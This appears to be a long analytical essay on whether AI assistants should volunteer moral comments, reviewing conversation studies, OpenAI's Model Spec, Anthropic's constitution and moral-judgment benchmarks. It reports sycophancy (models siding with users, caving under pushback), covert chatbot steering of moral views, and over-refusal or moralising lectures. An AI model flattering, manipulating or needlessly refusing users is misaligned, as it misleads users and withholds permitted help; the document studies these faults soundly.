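General reminders to be honest seem to do little, while a five-minute conversation can change people's moral judgments in whichever direction the designer chooses. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because researchers tested the reminders on people who were tempted by money, but tested the conversations only by asking people for ratings. After talking to a chatbot like the one in Hong Kong, the Sunday-night user might judge the illness story more harshly but still send it.

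There is still good reason to expect more from conversation, because it can respond to what the user believes. This also makes it more dangerous, since a chatbot can search for whatever argument moves a particular person, good or bad. The Hong Kong chatbot made people more lenient as well as stricter, and ChatGPT gave contradictory answers that both influenced people. Changing users' minds is therefore no evidence that an assistant improves them, and a developer that trained a model to change as many minds as possible might be training it to manipulate.

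An assistant may be able to persuade people without hiding its aim. The Hong Kong chatbot concealed what it was doing, which raises the earlier objections to covert influence, but ChatGPT's advice about the trolley problem stated its conclusion openly and still changed people's judgments. Whether openly raising a concern would also change what people do is a separate question. To find out, researchers could recruit people who have an awkward message to send and randomly give each person a draft alone, a draft with a general reminder about honesty, a draft with a note about one specific effect on the recipient, or a short conversation before the draft. They would then need permission to look at the messages people sent, instead of asking how they felt about lying.

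## What records of real conversations show

Few researchers have seen the messages people send after talking to an assistant, but several teams have analysed what people ask assistants and how the assistants reply. Much of this work comes from Anthropic, which holds the records of conversations with Claude. To protect users' privacy, its researchers mostly have language models sort and summarise the conversations instead of reading them themselves, so one version of Claude is usually assessing the replies of another.

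### What people ask about

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. A classifier picked out 37,657 of these, about 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, with questions such as "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?".

Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these conversations, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. Ethics was one of five subjects that made up the remaining quarter. Moral questions were probably more common than that suggests, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. A question about whether to back out of a job the user had accepted, for example, would normally count as a career question.

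### Agreeing with one side of the story

Anthropic used a classifier to check Claude's responses for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the user wanted to hear. Claude was sycophantic by this measure in 9% of guidance conversations. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Relationships were the topic of 12% of guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones (12% × 25% = 3%, out of 9%).

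Claude often agreed outright that the other person in a conflict was in the wrong, although it had only the user's account. Anthropic gives the example of a model agreeing that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user, or deliberately making them doubt their own perceptions. Claude also helped people find romantic intent in ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

Anthropic thinks pushback from users makes Claude more sycophantic. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. In one case, a person asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the person objected.

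However, the extra pushback explains very little of the high rate for relationships. If pushback adds nine percentage points to the chance of sycophancy, six more conversations with pushback in every hundred would raise the overall rate by only about half a point, while the gap between relationships and the other subjects is about 18 points. Pushback may have a stronger effect in relationship conversations, or one-sided accounts may matter more. The measure may also exaggerate the effect of pushback, since Claude can give in to a challenge only if somebody challenges it. Anthropic has since used these patterns in training, as a later section describes.

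*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, looked at disagreement in a wider range of conversations. It used 308,210 conversations from one week in February 2025 in which Claude's reply depended more on interpretation than on facts. A model classified how Claude responded to the values the user expressed. The last column below leaves out conversations in which the user expressed no values.

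| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of all these conversations | Share where the user expressed values |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 44% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 23% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% | 15% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 5% |

A low rate of resistance isn't necessarily a fault, because the values users expressed most often included authenticity, efficiency and clarity, which rarely call for an objection. Strong resistance mostly occurred when users seemed to be breaking Anthropic's rules, for instance by asking for hacking techniques, so it provides little evidence about how the assistant handles lawful lies.

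Reframing and mild resistance are closer to moral comment. But Huang and colleagues define mild resistance as "subtly introducing alternative values". That could describe either an open remark about the owner or a quiet attempt to steer the user, and the figures don't separate the two.

Most of those conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later models differ from each other. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* compared three newer models in July 2026, using 309,815 conversations. Sonnet 4.6 tended to be warm and deferential, while Opus 4.7 more often warned users of risks unprompted and challenged their assumptions. Claude was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. These differences were small compared with the variation between conversations, but whether the Sunday-night user hears about the owner could still depend partly on the model and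 the language.

### Asking Claude who is right

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They consider a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely reveal what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, which is the potential for a conversation to have one of these effects:

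- *Reality distortion*: the user may come away with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a conspiracy theory.
- *Value judgment distortion*: the user leaves moral judgments to Claude.
- *Action distortion*: the user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to Claude, such as what to write to a partner.

The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
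|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In a mild case involving value judgments, the user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion but keeps the final say. In a moderate case, Claude becomes the judge of right and wrong, as when a user says "tell me if I'm a good person". In a severe case, the user systematically hands over moral judgment to Claude ("I only trust your ethical guidance"). The 7,883 moderate and severe cases make up about 1 in 190 conversations.

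In these conversations, users asked questions such as "am I wrong?" and Claude answered confidently, most often about somebody's character. It called partners "narcissistic" and colleagues "toxic", and in some disputes it divided the blame in percentages. In one group of conversations, people having affairs asked whether they were justified. Claude described their spouses as "emotionally dead" and the affairs as "choosing authenticity", without raising the spouses' points of view or asking what the users thought about fidelity.

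Users rarely argued with these verdicts. According to the summaries, some acted on them by resigning, cutting off relatives or ending relationships. Yet Sharma and colleagues found no *actualised* value judgment distortion in the sample, meaning no visible sign that a user had reached a judgment contrary to their own values. The usual sign is regret, which users who remain happy with a verdict don't show. Regret over actions was easier to find. In about 50 cases, people sent messages to partners or relatives that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many then said things like "it wasn't me".

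The rates are approximate. The classifier's ratings were within one severity level of the human ratings more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can turn a mild case into a moderate one. Also, some of the partners Claude condemned may have been abusive, in which case a clear statement could have helped the user.

The definition of disempowerment also has limited use for judging how people treat each other. Suppose the Sunday-night user sincerely believes employers don't deserve honesty. Sending the illness story fits that user's values, so by this definition the assistant hasn't disempowered the user, however the story affects the owner. Sharma and colleagues leave for later research the question of how users may disempower other people through AI.

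Other companies' models also give moral opinions readily. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) tested four models, and none ever declined a request for an everyday moral judgment. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit opinion about 65% of the time, while the other three more often offered perspectives without a verdict.

Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, analysed 15,881 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT models. The models expressed more moral content than their users on all five themes measured: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In conversations between two people, both speakers expressed nearly the same amount. But the software scored moral language of every kind, so a story about a loyal soldier could count as much as a remark about the user's conduct. Newer models were less morally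 assertive.

### Relying on an oracle

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how users phrase their requests to see what they delegate to language models. They call a model an *oracle* when a user treats it as an authority on a subjective personal question. Their typology covers four tasks, each with an oracle role and an alternative in which the user does more of the thinking. The examples below apply this typology to the job offer.

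| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | *Interpreter*: "Does this email mean the owner is annoyed?" | *Contextualizer*: "What are a few ways to read this email?" |
| Judging | *Evaluator*: "Am I wrong to back out?" | *Deliberator*: "What might people say for and against backing out?" |
| Choosing what to do | *Decision-maker*: "Which job should I take?" | *Strategist*: "How could I compare these jobs?" |
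| Writing | *Ghost-writer*: "Write a message withdrawing from the job." | *Editor*: "Make my message shorter." |

The researchers used a model to sort messages from two public datasets. They took 60,376 prompts that might be personal or subjective from WildChat, which begins in 2023, and 8,526 prompts and replies by 1,058 users from ThoughtTrace, collected in 2026. In both datasets, users treated the model as an oracle in more than 90% of requests to understand or judge something, compared with about half of requests about choosing and writing. So people who ask whether they were wrong rarely ask for the considerations on each side.

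Public datasets may not reflect private use, so Cheng and colleagues also asked people to donate their ChatGPT or Claude histories. The 52 donors had sent 140,834 messages between December 2022 and August 2026. A program labelled the messages, and the donors shared the labels without the text. All of them already used AI for personal questions and had at least 50 past conversations, so they don't represent the general public.

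The oracle share of the donors' messages rose steadily over the period (a correlation with time of 0.80). The clearest increases were in requests to interpret people and to make decisions. The evidence is weaker for the Evaluator role, which covers moral verdicts as well as predictions and other assessments. Its share of the personal questions in WildChat rose, but its share of all prompts did not rise significantly. People therefore seem to be delegating more of their personal thinking to AI, but it is less clear that they are delegating more of their moral judgment. The models and their users both changed over these years, and the data can't separate the effects of the two changes.

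Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the role they used most. As a group, they ranked Deliberator second, when it was second to last, and Decision-maker fourth, when it was first. After seeing charts of their own use, 35 expressed surprise, and one "felt a little gross" about asking what to do more often than asking for help working it out. When asked for one change they would make, 19 said they would rely on AI less in this way.

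The charts may have encouraged that reaction, because they labelled the two kinds of use "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud of the first. Nobody followed up with the donors to see whether they changed.

### Two opposite faults

Records of real conversations contain evidence that AI assistants agree with users too readily and also make judgments that users should make themselves. An assistant that says "Your partner is gaslighting you" can do both at once, because it agrees with the user and condemns someone who isn't there to reply.

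A developer that corrects only one of these faults could make the other worse. If the Sunday-night user asks, "Is it OK to say someone is ill?", the answer "Yes, you owe them nothing" has both faults. "No, that would be wrong" would pass a test for sycophancy but still settles the question for the user. "People see this differently" gives no verdict, but may just be a way to avoid saying something unwelcome. A better answer is "The owner may hold the job open for you. Does that change how you see it?" It is frank about the effect on the owner and gives the user something to think about.

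A three-week experiment suggests that affirming users too much and contradicting them too much may both encourage them to use AI as an oracle. In the experiment, 1,015 people talked regularly to a chatbot that affirmed them, one that contradicted them, or a balanced one. Cheng and colleagues analysed the logs and found that oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% to the contradicting one and 4.4% to the balanced one. Over the three weeks, people with the contradicting chatbot increasingly asked it to evaluate things. The differences between the chatbots are small, but they are a reason to doubt that an assistant that often passes judgment will teach people to judge for themselves.

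### Whether users want moral comment

Users often say they want to be challenged more. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, 77% wished AI were better at providing alternative viewpoints and corrective information (reported in Slachmuijlder, *Designed to Agree*, 2026). When Cheng and colleagues asked the 52 donors how an AI system should answer subjective personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between being told what to do and getting help to reach their own conclusion. Another 22 leaned towards getting help, and 6 towards being told what to do.

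People's ratings of actual replies, however, suggest that those who want to think for themselves in general may still want an answer to an immediate problem. Claude users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. In a further test by Cheng and colleagues, 200 crowdworkers preferred replies that supplied an interpretation or decision over replies trained not to. When asked which reply would help them develop their own interpretation, they chose the replies trained not to supply one.

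*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) found that more religious people were more open to seeking moral advice from AI, mainly because they were more inclined to seek moral guidance from many sources. They were also more likely to see AI as a moral authority, which explained a smaller part of the link.

None of these results shows whether people want moral comments they haven't asked for. Someone who wants "corrective information" may want a wrong date corrected, not a remark about deceiving an employer. People who seek moral advice have already asked for it. Researchers could show people the six replies to the Sunday-night request and ask which they would want as the user and which as the owner.

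### What the transcripts leave out

Transcripts usually end before anyone acts. If a user copies the illness message and closes the window, the transcript is the same whether they send the message, rewrite it or decide not to send it. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked otherwise, and suggests interviewing people afterwards. It found that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned other sources of support, such as friends or professionals, but others may have had such support without mentioning it.

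The other person's account is also missing, for the classifier as well as for Claude. When the classifier marks a reply as sycophantic for condemning a partner, the label reflects only a judgment that Claude was too confident given the user's account. The partner may have behaved as the user said. The 25% rate for relationships therefore doesn't measure how often Claude's verdicts were wrong, and some of the other 75% of conversations may contain measured, reasonable replies based on a false story.

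The hardest thing to find is a comment that an assistant should have made but didn't. The guidance study would probably exclude the Sunday-night request because the user doesn't ask what to do. Huang and colleagues' method counts only values that users state explicitly, and this user states none. Cheng and colleagues would label the request Ghost-writer. One of their examples of that role is a student who asks for an email telling a professor that they are ill and need an extension, and the request would get the same label if the student weren't ill.

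Researchers could have a model search real conversations for lawful requests that would deceive or harm someone outside the conversation, and note whether each reply mentioned that person. They would still have to decide which of the replies that didn't mention the person should have, and reasonable people would disagree about many of them.

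## What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document describing how their models should behave, and each uses its own in training. Both companies want their models to raise some concerns, avoid lecturing and leave most decisions to the user. They differ more over lawful plans that harm someone else. OpenAI gives little direct guidance on these, while Anthropic has a rule that seems to apply but can plausibly be read in two ways.

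OpenAI first published its Model Spec on May 8, 2024. The version of October 29, 2026 is the eighth, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report. Anthropic published Claude's constitution on January 21, 2026. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describe it as an 84-page document written mainly for Claude that explains the reasons for its values. The Model Spec relies more on rules and includes sample replies marked as good or bad. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision increased this difference.

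Both documents describe how the developers want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### What a user can overrule

OpenAI gives every instruction one of five levels of authority:

- *Root*: nobody can override it.
- *System*: only OpenAI can change it.
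- *Developer*: businesses that build products on the model can change it.
- *User*: the user can override it by saying so.
- *Guideline*: it gives way whenever the context suggests that the user wants something else.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) puts as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, to give users more control and avoid paternalism. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

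Under this structure, the model should do what the user asks unless a higher-level instruction conflicts with it. In the 2025 version, root-level rules mostly concern catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaking the law and attempts to undermine the levels themselves. The Sunday-night request for a false excuse to an employer involves none of these, so the model should write the excuse by default. A business could change that default. For example, a career-coaching company could instruct the model to discourage false excuses, and the user could not simply switch that instruction off.

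OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues against letting models choose which instructions to follow based on their own view of what is good for society. This is a reasonable worry about a system with hundreds of millions of users. But it is a better argument against refusing requests than against commenting on them, because a user can still send whatever they like after the model says that the owner may hold the job open.

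### Concerns the user might share

The 2025 Model Spec, in a section called "Highlight possible misalignments", tells the model to point out briefly and respectfully when a conversation seems to conflict with longer-term goals it knows the user has. The model should not try to persuade the user, and should respect their decision once their position is clear.

In one of OpenAI's examples, which is close to the job request, a user says they are finally ready to quit and asks for a resignation letter. In the approved reply, the model acknowledges that this is a big step and asks whether they want to talk about it or go straight to the letter. In the rejected reply, it urges them to stay because jobs are hard to find. Whether to leave a job is mostly the user's own affair, and the example doesn't cover what the model should do if the letter contains a lie.

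The October 2026 version takes a similar approach. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model should consider how a user might react to useful facts, consequences they had missed, or a chance to reflect. The model can raise these things, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Under this rule, a model that predicts the user will regret the illness story can mention the owner, but it can't send an honest message instead, even if it predicts the user will be grateful later.

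日本時事新聞 describes a new example in which a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. Placing the order at once would ignore the earlier request, and refusing outright would apply it too strictly. In the approved reply, the model asks whether the user is making a deliberate exception or would like to wait before deciding.

The same reasoning would apply if the Sunday-night user had told the assistant last month that they wanted to stop inventing excuses. The assistant could then ask, "You said you wanted to stop doing this. Is tonight an exception?" This would be much easier to justify than an ordinary moral comment because the user set the standard and asked for help meeting it. Without that history, the assistant would be guessing at the user's goals.

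OpenAI has also added a rule for requests that conflict with a user's stated goal of learning a skill. The model should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose whether the model does the work or they do it together. It should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. The rule doesn't mention morals, but it would fit a user who has said they want to get better at difficult conversations.

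### The owner's place in the Model Spec

All of these rules start from something the user wants or might want. The October 2026 revision also gives some weight to other people. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. One of them, "care", includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). 日本時事新聞 adds that the people affected include those who appear in the model's work and those who use or rely on the result.

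The owner will rely on the message, so this principle seems to cover the owner, but it is less clear what it requires. Professional norms favour honesty with an employer, but social norms tolerate a lot of polite vagueness and some outright excuses. Saying "something has come up" is probably within the norms, and forging a hospital letter is clearly outside them. An invented illness is somewhere in between, and people would disagree about where. OpenAI may also have meant the principle to govern how the model carries out a task, rather than whether the user's purpose is good.

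A separate rule covers *side effects*, the consequences of a model's actions that go beyond the task. The model needs explicit and specific permission before it causes a side effect that harms others more than social norms allow. If the assistant used the user's email account to withdraw from the job and then also canceled a meeting the owner had arranged with a customer, the cancellation would be a side effect. The owner's false belief about the illness isn't one, because the user asked for it, so the rule doesn't protect the owner from the user's plan. OpenAI also moved this rule from the root level to the user level in October. Mowshowitz regrets this, though it may make little practical difference.

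The 2025 version tells the model to assume good intentions in most cases. If a user openly states an intention to harm others or otherwise act illegally, the model should withhold even information it would normally give. For example, it might answer a question about how shops detect theft, but decline if the user adds that they plan to steal something.

The Sunday-night user has told the model they intend to lie. If deceiving the owner counts as intending harm, the stricter rule applies and the model should not write the message. But the rule is in a section on illicit behaviour and its wording pairs harm with illegality, so it probably doesn't extend to a lawful lie. The rule would apply if the user wanted to use the illness story to keep a signing bonus.

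### What Anthropic counts as disrespect

Anthropic tells Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters within their "own life and purview". In its example, a user wants a software bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong. Claude can voice its concerns, but should then try to fix the bug the user's way. In the job example, leaving is within the user's purview, but what the owner believes about the reason is at least partly the owner's business. The bug example doesn't cover matters that are partly someone else's business.

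Anthropic wants Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and suggests drawing on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life. People generally regard flattery and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. Anthropic also lists lecturing or moralising unasked among the faults of an overcautious assistant, along with adding needless caveats and assuming bad intent on thin evidence.

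Anthropic also wants Claude to give honest opinions and to point out things people may not want to hear. This is compatible with the instruction not to lecture only if an unsolicited moral comment can be frank without being a lecture. "The owner may hold the job open for you" is one sentence about a specific consequence, and most people wouldn't call it a lecture. A paragraph on the importance of trust in working life would be a lecture, even if all of it were true. The constitution gives no test for telling frank comments from lectures and leaves that to Claude's judgment.

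The 2025 Model Spec's narrower rules on tone warn against condescension, unprompted personal comments and preachy refusals. In borderline cases, the model should explain why it can't fully comply while acknowledging that the user probably means no harm. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance in October 2026, but the new rule about skills still warns against unwanted lectures.

### Deceiving someone on the user's behalf

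The most relevant rule in either document is in Anthropic's list of standards for professional work. Anthropic asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position. Its examples include flagging a course of action that seems mistaken while respecting the final decision of the *principal* (someone whose instructions Claude acts on, such as the user), and not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf.

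On a narrow reading, the standard applies only when Claude itself deals with a third party. Claude would be deceiving the owner if it emailed them and answered their questions on the user's behalf, but if it only writes a draft, the user does the deceiving. This reading fits the constitution's honesty rules, which cover only what Claude sincerely asserts.

Read broadly, the standard covers writing a lie for somebody to send, because that deceives a third party on their behalf. The comparison with professionals supports this reading, since a lawyer would refuse to put the illness in a letter to the firm. However, the lawyer would be signing the letter, unlike a ghostwriter. Applied strictly, the broad reading would also stop Claude from helping with a surprise party. The standard is best read as giving Claude a reason to hesitate, which becomes stronger as the deception becomes more harmful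 and as Claude does more of it.

The answer therefore depends mostly on weighing harms. Anthropic lists several considerations besides probability, severity and reversibility, and in the job example these support different answers.

| Consideration | In the job example |
|---|---|
| How much Claude's help adds | Little, since the user could write the excuse unaided |
| Whether those at risk have consented | The owner has not |
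| Whether Claude is a direct or distant cause | Claude writes the words, but the user decides whether to send them |
| Signs of harmful intent | The user admits that the story is false, but seems to want an easy exit rather than to hurt anyone |

Anthropic also holds Claude more responsible for harm it causes directly than for harm that happens through someone else's free choice. It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who taught a lockpicking class to a future burglar. Writing the illness message is worse than teaching the class, because Claude produces the words that do the harm, for one person whose purpose it knows. But the message does far less harm than a burglary. Most people who weigh these points would probably let Claude write it, and some would reasonably decide that Claude should leave out the illness.

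If Claude does leave it out, it must say so. Anthropic considers it dishonest to give a watered-down result while pretending otherwise. Claude doesn't always have to explain why it is declining, but it should not quietly do something different from what the user asked. This rules out the earlier example, in which an assistant asked to check spelling also softens the excuse.

### Applying both documents to the six replies

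| Response | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Help in silence | Allowed, and probably the default | Probably allowed, though a broad reading of the rule on deceiving third parties counts against it |
| Help and add a relevant fact | Encouraged, if the user may not know it | Encouraged, since Claude should share useful information by default |
| Ask a question | Allowed, if the answer could change what the user wants | Allowed, if it isn't a disguised lecture |
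| Nudge | Doubtful, if the order of the drafts is meant to steer the user | Doubtful, unless Claude would be comfortable disclosing its purpose |
| State a concern once, then help | Allowed, especially if the user has overlooked the effect on the owner | Allowed |
| Decline the false part and do the rest | Hard to justify, since no rule clearly forbids the lie | Allowed, if Claude is open about it |

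The largest difference is in the last row. To decline to mention the illness, an OpenAI model needs a rule with enough authority to override the user's request, and the principle of care is probably too vague to provide one. Claude can decline based on its overall judgment. But Anthropic also treats unhelpfulness as a real downside, so Claude needs a better reason to decline than mild discomfort.

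In the table, the user wants to leave for convenience and the assistant only writes a draft. If the user explains that the owner made a sexual remark, both documents would support writing the excuse without comment. If the assistant sends the message itself and keeps up the story in later emails, Anthropic's rule against deceiving third parties clearly applies. Under OpenAI's rules, the answer would still depend mostly on what counts as a social norm.

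### When the user already knows and doesn't care

Suppose the assistant mentions that the owner may hold the job open, and the user replies, "I know. That's their problem." OpenAI's main reason for having the assistant mention this is that the user might have overlooked it, and that reason no longer applies. The user's position is clear, so the assistant should respect it and write the message.

Anthropic's reason still applies, because Claude should give the owner's interests some weight whether or not the user does. But Claude has little more to say, since repeating the concern would be moralising. It has to choose between writing the message and openly declining part of it. This is better than continuing to argue, because it separates the question of whether the assistant has said enough from what it is willing to write, and the user quickly finds out what help they will get.

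The companies also differ over persuasion. In the section on misalignments, OpenAI tells the model to note a conflict without trying to change the user's mind. Anthropic allows legitimate persuasion, such as sharing evidence and giving good arguments. Claude may appeal to a user's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. For example, it could say that the story is likely to get out because the user's industry is small, but only if that is true. If the user argued that employers lie to applicants all the time, Claude could answer the argument, while an OpenAI model following the 2025 rule would mostly avoid disputing it.

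Both companies restrict covert influence. The 2025 Model Spec forbids a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or omission. Anthropic tells Claude that if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test is close to the publicity principle discussed earlier.

Neither company specifies how often an assistant may raise the same kind of concern with a user. OpenAI's new rules on memory suggest part of an answer. The model should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations so that users don't have to repeat them. A user who once said "please don't comment on my excuses" should therefore not get another such comment a month later. The model should also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and should not conclude from one made-up illness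 that the user is a habitual liar.

### Criticism of the documents

Mowshowitz's main complaint about the October revision is that many of its new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The examples discussed here support his complaint. The person who sends the angry email might regret it, and the person who wants the lava cake had asked for help resisting it, so in both cases a pause serves the user's own interests. An example in which the user has no regrets and somebody else bears the harm, such as the Sunday-night request, would be much more informative. OpenAI has invited the public to say where they disagree with the balance it has struck, so anyone could propose such a case.

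He also objects that OpenAI removed instructions such as "love humanity" and "be curious" and described this as cutting guidance on style. He thinks loving humanity is not a matter of style. The loss may be small in the job example, since "love humanity" gives a model even less guidance about the owner than the new principle of care does. But such instructions could affect how a model behaves when no specific rule applies, as here.

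The 2025 Model Spec lists three goals for OpenAI: empowering users and developers, preventing serious harm, and maintaining OpenAI's "license to operate" by avoiding legal and reputational damage. None of these protects an employer misled by a lawful excuse, because the employer isn't the user, the harm isn't serious, and a lawsuit against OpenAI is very unlikely. Anthropic has similar commercial incentives, since its customers are also the people who request such messages, not the people who receive them. But it has a written rule about deceiving third parties, which critics can at least hold it to.

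Anthropic's reliance on judgment also has a drawback. OpenAI defends its default rules partly by arguing that a model working everything out from general principles would be less predictable. Claude could give two users with the same Sunday-night request different replies, one with the illness and one without, and both would be consistent with the constitution. This resembles the inconsistent moral screening that Pepper complained about in lawyers. Replies should vary less under OpenAI's approach, but in this case they may all be polished lies that don't mention the owner.

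The two companies could borrow from each other. OpenAI could add an example in which the harm falls on someone outside the conversation, and Anthropic could state whether writing a lie for the user to send counts as deceiving a third party. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the revision's aim as good judgment in situations that instructions don't explicitly address. A model is more likely to learn that judgment from hard cases than from easy ones, such as a request for cake.

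## Tests of models' moral comments

A test of whether a model raises real concerns and otherwise just does the task has to measure both when the model comments and how, because a well-timed comment can still be condescending. Most existing tests cover only part of this, usually with users who have asked for a verdict or want to break a rule.

### Two kinds of mistake

A model can stay silent when it should comment, or comment when it should stay silent. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help, and 50 of their requests warrant a moral comment. Model A comments on 90% of those 50 and on 60% of the other 950. Model B comments on 70% and 5%. (All these numbers are invented.)

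| | Model A | Model B | A model that never comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful comments | 45 | 35 | 0 |
| Missed comments | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| Needless comments | 570 | About 48 | 0 |
| Share of its comments that are useful | 7% | 42% | None made |
| Requests it handles correctly | 43% | 94% | 95% |

A useful test has to report the rates of both missed and needless comments. Counting only missed comments would favour model A, which comments needlessly to more than half of all users. The silent model would have the advantage if only needless comments counted, and also on overall accuracy, because so few requests warrant a comment.

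The choice between models A and B depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Model A makes 10 more warranted comments than model B, but also about 522 more needless ones. A is better only if missing a warranted comment is more than 52 times as bad as making a needless one. That might be true for plans that would ruin somebody, but probably not for false excuses to employers.

*Blind Refusal* measured both kinds of mistake for a related problem. Its 1,290 cases included the requests about bad rules and a control group about fair rules that the user simply wanted to evade. On average, models gave usable help with 24.6% of the requests about bad rules and 4.2% of the controls. Models in the GPT-5.4 family helped with only 8% to 11% of the requests about bad rules. Grok-4 helped with 58%, but also with 33.5% of the controls.

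The paper concludes that Grok-4 is more permissive, not more discriminating. Whether that is right depends on whether its rates of helping against bad rules and fair ones are compared by difference or by ratio. Grok-4's rates differ by 24.5 percentage points, slightly more than the average gap of about 20. But Grok-4 was only 1.7 times as likely to help against a bad rule as against a fair one, while the average model was nearly 6 times as likely. Giving both rates is more informative than combining them into a single figure.

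The study's headline refusal rate of 75% includes replies that offered sympathy or a legal alternative but not the help the user wanted, and some people would find such replies reasonable. The researchers also kept only cases of obvious injustice, so the results don't cover disputed rules. They scored only whether a model helped, so one that helped after a long lecture got the same score as one that helped without comment.

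### Verdicts that depend on how the user tells the story

An assistant's reason for commenting on a plan should be what the user intends to do, not how the user describes it. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested how much the description matters. They had a model rewrite each of 2,939 AITA posts in 11 ways that preserved the underlying conflict, then asked four models, all now old, who was at fault. They also varied the instructions for a smaller sample.

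| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (asking again) | 4% to 13%, depending on the model |
| A trivial edit, such as different weather | 7.5% |
| A short cue, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| A neutral retelling in the first or third person | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Giving the post with no instruction to judge it | 55% |

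The neutral retellings also removed the forum's language. Verdicts changed in 21.3% of cases when the retelling stayed in the first person, and in 27.3% when it switched to the third person. The effect may therefore come more from removing the style of a Reddit post than from changing the narrator.

The cues didn't always lead the models to side with the narrator. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody, but three blamed him when the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Across all the posts, this kind of self-justification slightly increased the share of verdicts against the narrator.

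The last row of the table is the most relevant to unsolicited comment. When the models received a post without instructions to judge it, the share of replies that put the fault on the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. About a fifth of the replies contained no verdict. The posts usually ask who was wrong, so blame might be even rarer if the user wanted only a draft. So a model that condemns the illness story in a test may never mention the owner to the Sunday-night user.

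These figures for free-form replies are rough because a model sorted the replies into verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample by hand agreed on the exact verdict only 66% of the time, but on whether the reply blamed the narrator 89% of the time.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* uses a similar comparison to measure deference. A model judges each conflict twice, once as the poster tells it and once in a neutral third-person version. It scores 1 if it blames the poster less in the poster's telling, 0 if it blames the poster more, and ½ if the verdict is the same. An average above 0.5 means the model tends to favour the person talking to it. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56.

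These results suggest that recent models do not systematically favour the person telling the story. But a model that changed every verdict, half in the user's favour and half against, would also score 0.5. The average can show a bias towards the user but not the instability that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found, so a test needs to count the changes in each direction.

### Telling tact from flattery

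*Conversational receptiveness* is language that shows the speaker is willing to engage with a view they may not share, for example by acknowledging it before disagreeing. "I can see why you're dreading that conversation, but the owner may hold the job open for you" is receptive without endorsing the lie.

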